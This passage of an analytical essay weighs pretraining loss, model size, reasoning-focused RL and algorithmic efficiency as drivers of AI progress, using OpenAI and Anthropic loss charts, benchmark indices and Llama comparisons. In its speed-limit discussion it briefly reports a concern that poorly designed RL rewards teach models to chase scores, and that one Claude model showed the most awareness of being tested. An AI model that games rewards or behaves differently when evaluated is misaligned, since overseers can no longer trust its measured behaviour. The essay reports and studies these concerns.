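where s sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an s of 0.1, both invented for illustration. A model with an ability of 130 would get 27% of the questions right, one at 150 would get 73%, and one at 170 would get 95%.

The distances between models depend partly on the formula, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

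The figures below come from the two companies' charts, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pachocki gives the approximate losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss (OpenAI's test) | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
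| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss (Anthropic's test) | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
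| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
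| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as available to the public, so the AECI columns don't give a fair ranking of the two companies.

### Large gains at the same loss

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The losses are so close that the three probably started from the same base model or very similar ones. If they did, better pretraining explains almost none of the gain, and most of it came from RL and the long chains of thought that RL taught the models to use.

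Epoch AI, which built the original index, finds a similar difference between the two reasoning models. It scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. Epoch also reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but scores rose by 2.9 points from 3.5 to 3.6 and by 7.6 points from 3.6 to 3.7, which was the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

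Part of these gains depends on compute used when the model answers a question. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, whereas GPT-4o usually begins its answer straight away. RL makes the extra tokens useful, but o3 would score lower if it had to answer at once. Comparing o3 with GPT-4o therefore measures the combined effect of different training and more compute per question.

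### GPT-4.5, a bigger model without the new training

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of size at the frontier. OpenAI hasn't said how many parameters it has or how much text it was trained on. In a recorded discussion, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the team was aiming for another tenfold jump. By OpenAI's convention, a whole version number stood for a hundredfold increase, so half a number stood for about tenfold. The team had to spread the training over several computing clusters because no single one was large enough.

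OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o. A model that uses more parameters on each token costs more to run, so GPT-4.5 was probably much larger than GPT-4o. But prices also depend on demand, hardware and profit margins, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate its parameter count from them.

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people were still disappointed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Across all the benchmarks in AECI, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 132.9, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as GPT-4.5, scored 140.5.

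GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.5 than o3 is, because neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had gone through the heavy RL that produced o1 and o3. o3 also has a different base model from GPT-4.5. Commentators took GPT-4.5's release as a sign that larger models had stopped bringing worthwhile gains, but comparing it with o3 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

| | Ordinary later training | Heavy RL for reasoning |
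|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o1: 142.5; o3: 149 |
| Loss of 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | No OpenAI model from that period |

In the first column, the larger model scores 10 points higher. In the first row, RL adds 15.5 points with o1 and 22 with o3. Whatever OpenAI changed in pretraining helped less than RL did, and the resulting model was far more expensive to run.

The empty cell, GPT-4.5 with o3's RL, matters most for the question of size. If the two gains were additive, that model would have scored 159. If a better base model makes RL more productive, as it did in the chess experiments, it would have scored higher. TheZvi notes that GPT-5.5, from 2026, has a loss similar to GPT-4.5's, but by then OpenAI had also improved its RL, so comparing GPT-5.5 with o3 would again mix the effects of the base model and RL.

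The 10 points don't isolate the effect of size either, because GPT-4.5 came nine months after GPT-4o and OpenAI had presumably improved its data and methods in that time. The team also said that data had begun to limit their work more than compute in some respects. If GPT-4.5 had too little new text for its size, the gain understates what a model that large could do with enough text. That would fit the small experiments in which the benefit of extra parameters levelled off when text was scarce.

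AECI may also undervalue what GPT-4.5 did well. OpenAI's researchers described its improvements as broader knowledge, more common sense and a better grasp of nuance. Benchmarks measure these poorly because most benchmarks need answers that a program can check. RL trains models on the same kind of answer. An index built from benchmarks could therefore rate o3 further above GPT-4.5 than their usefulness to an ordinary writer or adviser justifies.

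### Pachocki's case for pretraining

Pachocki thinks later training draws out abilities already latent in the base model, and this view can explain o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing, and RL then trained models to do so reliably.

The history since GPT-2 supports this account. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. Once losses fell below 0.8, models became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics. These abilities appeared in models whose pretraining objective was still to predict the next token, without OpenAI designing a separate system for each one.

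The strongest example comes from mathematics. For more than a year, OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, important results began to arrive one after another. Pachocki recalls reading a single Slack thread with solutions to questions that colleagues had thought about for years. OpenAI was already posing such problems, so the change can't simply be due to someone finally asking. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't claim to know which ones.

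In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models' ability to reason without written steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A model that answers at once can't use the long chains of thought that account for much of RL's benefit. So even if RL explains most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, pretraining seems to determine how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Kaplan accepts that the number of tasks models can do this way rises as loss falls.

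OpenAI was also improving its later training, which weakens the mathematics results as evidence that lower loss caused the gains. A model with lower loss would normally also have newer RL. TheZvi makes this objection, noting that almost everything about the models gets better over time. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give the same RL to base models with losses of, say, 0.80 and 0.76, and test both on the same open problems. It hasn't published such an experiment.

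Even if Pachocki is right about loss, it doesn't follow that size is what matters, because a company can also lower its loss with more or better text or a better training recipe. Pachocki attributes the 2026 drop in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI's own contributions. We can't tell from this how much larger the models became.

### Kaplan's reply

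Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, writes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A company whose base model matches the loss of GPT-4o's on the same test can expect to reach roughly GPT-4o's level with ordinary later training. How far beyond that it gets depends on RL. OpenAI kept improving its models well after o3, while the loss of GPT-5.2 was, on TheZvi's reading, still close to GPT-4's. So a base model with a loss of about 0.90 could probably support a higher score than o3's 149.

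Kaplan's figures are compatible with an upper limit on how far RL can raise a base model's capability. Suppose a base model could score at most 170, even with ideal RL. GPT-4o and o3 would still have the scores they have, and better RL would still raise those scores until some later model got close to 170 and stopped improving. Loss alone doesn't show where that limit is. Pachocki's view that RL draws out what the model learned in pretraining could therefore still be right, since there may have been a lot left to draw out.

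Anthropic's unreleased models allow a rough comparison between models that differ in loss but had more similar later training. The table below pairs each unreleased model with a released one from within about two months of it, so the two probably benefited from similar RL methods.

| Unreleased model from | Released model | How much lower the unreleased model's loss was | How much higher its AECI was |
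|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.012 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.012 | 6.9 |

The model with the lower loss scored higher every time, but the gain in score varied nearly sixfold for about the same difference in loss. One reason may be that Anthropic had finished the later training for only some of the unreleased models, or for none of them. The dates are also imperfect, because a released model may have finished training months before its release.

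Later models also scored higher at about the same loss. The unreleased August model and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later, have losses of 0.238 and 0.237, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher. The August model also scores below Opus 5.5, which has a higher loss. These differences are small enough that benchmark noise could explain some of them. Together with the Sonnet models, they suggest that both kinds of training were still improving Anthropic's models in 2026.

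The disagreement matters for policy because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders then proposed, on 30 November, flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Such a limit could also push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier RL, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result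 preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a further worry at Anthropic that companies waiting at a limit would use the time to find better ways to train.

### The steep fall of 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed for much of 2023 to 2025 and then dropped quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the company's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as about 4 to 10.

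If the faster rate continued, OpenAI would lower the loss from its unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. Pachocki expects further new abilities at that level. At the older rate, the same drop would take nearly a year and a half. Extrapolating from less than a year of models is risky in either case, particularly since Pachocki expects the fall to slow as the loss approaches its unknown minimum.

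Capability gains didn't speed up nearly as much. METR found no comparable acceleration in ECI and concluded that the relationship between the two measures is unstable. The AECI scores are consistent with this. OpenAI's best score rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, when the loss barely changed. It rose by another 27.4 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, although the loss fell by 0.141. These averages could hide a faster rise during 2026, but not one that matches a sevenfold change in loss.

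The figures from this period don't support Pachocki's conjecture that smaller reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If anything, each reduction in loss went with a smaller rise in the index than before. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the earlier rise came mostly from reasoning models and had little to do with loss. The conjecture may also apply only when loss is much closer to its minimum.

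The change at Anthropic was milder. Its models' loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.031 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the unreleased model of November 2026. Again, averages over such long periods can hide a sharp bend. In a separate investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). TheZvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

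The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. TheZvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. A small test set makes individual values noisier, but noise alone would be unlikely to shift the values for one recent model after another in the same direction.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could explain part of the flat stretch. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the chart corrects for this. If a piece of code has a total loss of 225 and the old tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the new tokenizer splits it into 230 longer tokens, the loss per token is 0.98, although the model predicts the code equally well. Without a correction, the chart would understate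 the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Suleyman suggests that companies report the loss per byte of text instead, which avoids this problem, but they would still need to use the same test data for the figures to be comparable.

The choice of code as test data might explain the steep part of the curve, though the switch wouldn't. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous things that can improve pretraining. A company that wants better programming models will probably raise that share, and its models' loss on code may then fall faster than their loss on history or law. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

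The age of the code could matter too. If the snapshot is recent, newer models have an advantage because their training data includes more code that uses the same libraries and conventions. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the snapshot, OpenAI's newer models would have a further advantage, since that code would resemble text they may well have been trained on. OpenAI could test for these effects by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

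### Trends that are hard to separate

Kaplan's comparison covers few models, since the tables give both a loss and a score for only five from OpenAI and ten from Anthropic. Three of the Anthropic models are listed with the same loss. Over the same years, both companies also increased RL, improved their data, changed their architectures and gave models more tokens to think with. Any two of these would correlate strongly across model generations even if only one of them mattered.

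RL on one model can also affect the pretraining of the next. Companies use models that have already been through RL to write synthetic text, and some of that text may go into the next base model's pretraining data. The new model's loss on code could then fall because of useful examples that would not have existed without RL, but people would credit the improvement to pretraining.

Even a single model's loss depends on details that have little to do with its ability. Kaplan explains that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training objective. A company that changed these settings for ordinary reasons would shift its loss curve by accident. Such changes could easily obscure a difference of 0.002 but are unlikely to obscure one of 0.14.

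The figures' main omission is model size. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, and parameter counts would be even more useful for judging whether a bigger model is enough. Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than outsiders had assumed, so a falling loss isn't a reliable sign of a much bigger training run, let alone a much bigger model.

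Anthropic may already have most of the data for a better test. Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have progressively larger base models, and Anthropic put them through later training as one batch. The table includes the two largest. Fable 5.2 has a loss 0.006 lower than Opus 5.5 and scores 2 points higher. These gains are modest, but without the parameter counts, no one outside the company can tell whether Fable 5.2 is 20% bigger than Opus 5.5 or five times as big.

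## How size, compute and method have shared past progress

Most frontier AI companies stopped publishing parameter counts after 2022. Exact figures exist for older models and for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Outsiders can only estimate the sizes of GPT-4 and most later leading models, using leaks, prices and speed.

### Published sizes

| Model | Date | Total parameters (billions) | Used on each token (billions) |
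|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 175 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 530 | 530 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 | 540 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 405 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about 1,000 | 32 |

DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many small blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs. The active count, which is the number of parameters used on each token, determines how much compute the model needs, so the active count is the N in C ≈ 6 × N × D. DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but training it on a similar amount of text took less than a tenth of the compute.

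For these models, "bigger" can therefore mean having more parameters in total or using more on each token. Kimi K2 has nearly six times as many parameters as GPT-3 in total but uses fewer than a fifth as many on each token.

### Estimates for closed models

GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, released two years earlier. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was widely reported to have 1.8 trillion, about ten times as many as GPT-3, though OpenAI never confirmed the figure. If that trend had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an Epoch AI article, that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

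Erdil estimated these figures mainly from speed and price. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so a smaller model runs faster on the same hardware. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil combined these speeds and prices with a model of the cost of running such systems on rented chips, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then GPT-4o would be much smaller than GPT-4.

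In Epoch AI's index, GPT-4o scores 128 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. The difference is well within the margin of error, so GPT-4o was about as capable as the original, with far fewer parameters.

### Why companies made models smaller

The main reason was the cost of serving users. The Chinchilla rule minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but after ChatGPT launched, companies also had to pay to generate enormous numbers of answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it.

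The best size for a model depends on how much it will be used. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Training it would take 30% more compute. But once users had generated about 2.5 trillion tokens, the smaller model would have used less compute overall. After 25 trillion tokens, the totals would be about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the smaller model and 4.1 × 10²⁴ for Chinchilla.

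This trade has a limit. According to the same formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it was trained on. But the formula holds data and methods fixed, and Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, scores about 6 points higher than Chinchilla on Epoch's index.

Erdil gives several other reasons why models shrank. Developers switched from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, which recommends smaller models. Reasoning models may write ten tokens for every one they show the user, which makes speed more valuable. Companies also began using compute to generate synthetic training text, which raises the cost of training without making the model larger. Finally, they could distil a large model into a smaller one, and Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably did this for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

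### The return to larger models

Most of these were one-off changes, so Erdil expected the next generation to return to GPT-4's size or slightly exceed it. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably did. But Transformer cites an Epoch estimate that GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations.

In spring 2026, a leak revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model called Mythos that was larger than Opus, its largest until then (TheZvi, *AI #162*). Anthropic didn't say how much larger. An estimate in the LessWrong forum discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* put the training compute for Mythos and for an OpenAI model codenamed Spud at about 10²⁷ operations. It assumed that each company could use about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, for three months at 40% of their top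 speed. The companies may have used far less compute than they had available.

The consultancy Omdia found that frontier parameter counts had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026). The 5% figure depends heavily on the starting point. Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, already had 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, although it used only a small fraction of them on each token. Total counts have barely grown since that model, but they have grown roughly tenfold since GPT-3, if the reports about GPT-4 are right.

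### Most Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). That figure is about 320 times the compute used for GPT-3 and a tenth of the estimate for Mythos. Kaplan said "most", so the Mythos estimate is compatible with the statement if Mythos is an exception.

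The disclosure also gives a rough upper limit on size. If Anthropic trained a model on, for illustration, 40 trillion tokens with less than 10²⁶ operations, it could have had at most about 420 billion active parameters, and fewer if RL used part of the compute. The total parameter count could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, the same day attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Some of the models below the limit had advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that capabilities could improve even faster as AI takes on more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the figure may not be typical of other companies.

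Lawmakers also use training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as did a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ for large developers since June. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.8 each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years.

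### Better models of the same size

Meta kept releasing Llama models with about 70 billion parameters, so they make it easier to see what changed besides size. The scores in the table come from Epoch.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 109 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 114 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 119 |
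| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 15 trillion | 125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 127 |

The score rose by 18 points in 22 months with almost no change in size. Training compute increased about elevenfold, and nearly all of that increase came from the extra text. The last 8 points came without much more text, so they must have come mostly from better data and later training. Epoch's margins of error for these models are wide, sometimes spanning more than 20 points, but the ranges for the oldest and newest models don't overlap.

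Size still mattered within each generation. Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter version scores 94, while the 70-billion-parameter version scores 114. With the same text, ten times the parameters and ten times the compute raised the score about as much as 22 months of other improvements did.

Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took similar amounts of compute to train, about 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations, despite their difference in size. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters, but Meta trained it on over seven times as much text. It scores 117, slightly higher than Llama 2 70B's 114.

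### How much compute a better method saves

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a certain loss took 10²³ operations in 2022 and 10²² in 2024, methods had become ten times as efficient. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023, improving by a factor of 2.8 each year. Training compute grew by a factor of about ten million over a similar period. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute therefore accounts for about 60% of the combined increase and better methods for about 40%.

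Estimates like these depend on the models in the sample. A forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a far higher rate for companies catching up with an earlier model's performance. A commenter objected that the result came mainly from including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match these two with much less compute, so including them exaggerates how much the best methods had improved.

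Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, removed one modern feature at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most features saved less than half the compute. The improvements, including the switch from LSTMs (an older kind of network) to transformers, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

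### A method that pays off only at scale

The missing gains turned out to depend on scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size set of numbers, while a transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predict the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers do, but stop improving after roughly a hundred tokens while transformers keep getting better. This advantage makes little difference in a tiny model, which is still learning which words are common, and becomes much more important once a model has learned the easy patterns.

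Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at several sizes and compared the compute they needed.

| Where they compared the two | Extra compute an LSTM needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times | Measured |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 times | Measured |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77 times | Estimated |
| Compute typical of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² operations) | 352 times | Extrapolated |

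The figure for 2023 assumes an older transformer design sized by Kaplan's rule. Replacing that rule with Chinchilla's adds a factor of 3.7. This gain also depends on scale, since the two rules give similar model sizes when compute is small but very different ones when it is large. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers and the change in sizing together account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Ho's total of 22,000 is 6.5 times their total of 3,360.

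The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's. A small error in how fast LSTMs improve would change the result considerably, and researchers have spent much less effort on finding good settings for large LSTMs than for large transformers. But even the measured gain ranged from 7.9 to 29 times, so one number can't describe how much the change helped.

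### Why the credit can't be divided cleanly

Suppose a developer replaces LSTMs with transformers and uses ten million times as much compute. In round numbers close to those in the table, the switch is worth 8 times as much compute at the small budget and 350 times as much at the large one. The new model is as good as an LSTM trained with 3.5 billion times the original compute.

If the developer switches to the new method first and then scales up, the method accounts for a factor of 8 and scale for a factor of about 440 million. If it scales up first, scale accounts for a factor of 10 million and the method for 350. Measured in logarithms, the method's share is 9% in the first case and 27% in the second, although the developer starts and finishes with the same models. The difference comes from combining the method with scale, and no experiment can assign it to either one.

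The measured rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same type of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, increasing the compute but not changing the method. Its methods seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs. But they show no progress compared with ordinary dense transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient.

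This makes it hard to interpret the claim in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithmic progress is perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress. It could be a reasonable estimate of how much progress would slow if companies stopped finding better methods. But if training compute had never grown, more than the remaining 20% to 40% of the progress would have been lost, because some of the methods would have been worth much less.

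In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI that automates research could improve rapidly with a roughly fixed supply of compute. If past gains came largely from using new methods in ever larger runs, they would overstate how fast such AI could improve. Davidson argues that this problem is small because AI companies probably measure progress by comparing their methods with last year's rather than with those of a decade ago.

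In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the efficiency gain is 2.5 times. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the first two models.

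The argument is sound for comparisons one year apart, but Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and the numbers in the example are made up. A newly discovered method could also have a much larger effect at scale than it does in the example. Davidson calls on companies to publish the measurements needed to check.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

Epoch found that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year over two recent years, compared with about 8 points a year over the two years before. The change came around April 2024. On METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, progress sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

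Erdil estimates that the leading models shrank just before progress sped up, which is hard to explain if parameter counts drive progress. This doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the speedup. The first of them, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the change, but that date was fitted to a few dozen noisy scores and could easily be off by that much.

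Some of the acceleration may also have been temporary. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1. A company can increase RL a hundredfold and only about double its total compute. Another hundredfold increase would raise RL to 10,000 units and the total about fiftyfold. A new training method can therefore bring rapid gains while it uses little compute, and then become limited by compute like the old one.

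The clearest evidence about compute comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. In the passages TheZvi quotes, METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

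That doesn't mean compute had stopped growing or helping. If training compute quadruples every year, it may add the same number of points each year, in which case any acceleration has to come from something else. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR ruled out training compute.

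Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that METR's account gives too little weight to the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute so that people can test the additional ideas, the pace of progress doubles. Tadepalli expects that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute this way, and estimates that AI then accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. These figures come from an equation whose exponents are assumed, though Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on that particular equation.

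On either account, Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the size of its training runs. But if Tadepalli is right, better methods also depend on compute, because finding them takes experiments.

### Small models that learned from large ones

Scientific American reports that in 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on the exam questions in MMLU had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion had done it. Over roughly the same period, the magazine reports, the price of using a model at that level fell from about $20 per million tokens to 7 cents. These figures alone don't show whether all 540 billion parameters were necessary in the earlier model.

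Microsoft trained the small model, Phi-3-mini, partly on text written by other language models. Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to reproduce a larger model's predictions, which give a small model more information than ordinary text does. After "The weather today is", a web page might contain the word "cold", but the larger model's predictions also show that "warm" and "wet" would have been plausible and that "seventeen" would not. The small model can therefore learn from one sentence what it might otherwise need many sentences to learn.

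Something similar may have happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and instead of releasing it had used it to generate training data and score answers for Sonnet. Anthropic never confirmed this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. He was describing training from 9 to 12 months earlier, so his denial may not cover the updated Sonnet of October 2024. The report is therefore weak evidence that small frontier models need larger models to help train them.

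Larger teacher models can't explain all the progress of small models. Llama 3 8B overtook Llama 2 70B mainly because it was trained on more and better text, although Meta used Llama 2 to help choose that text. For the next generation, Llama 3.1, Meta said it used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the later training of the smaller ones. Both methods produced small models that did better than much larger ones from a year or two before, but the largest model in each family still scored highest.

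Small models now have abilities that first appeared in much larger ones, so those abilities can fit into far fewer parameters. That doesn't mean a small model could have developed them first. When DeepSeek experimented with a 32-billion-parameter model, copying a stronger model worked much better than reinforcement learning alone, which suggests that a small model can learn much more from a stronger one than it can discover by itself.

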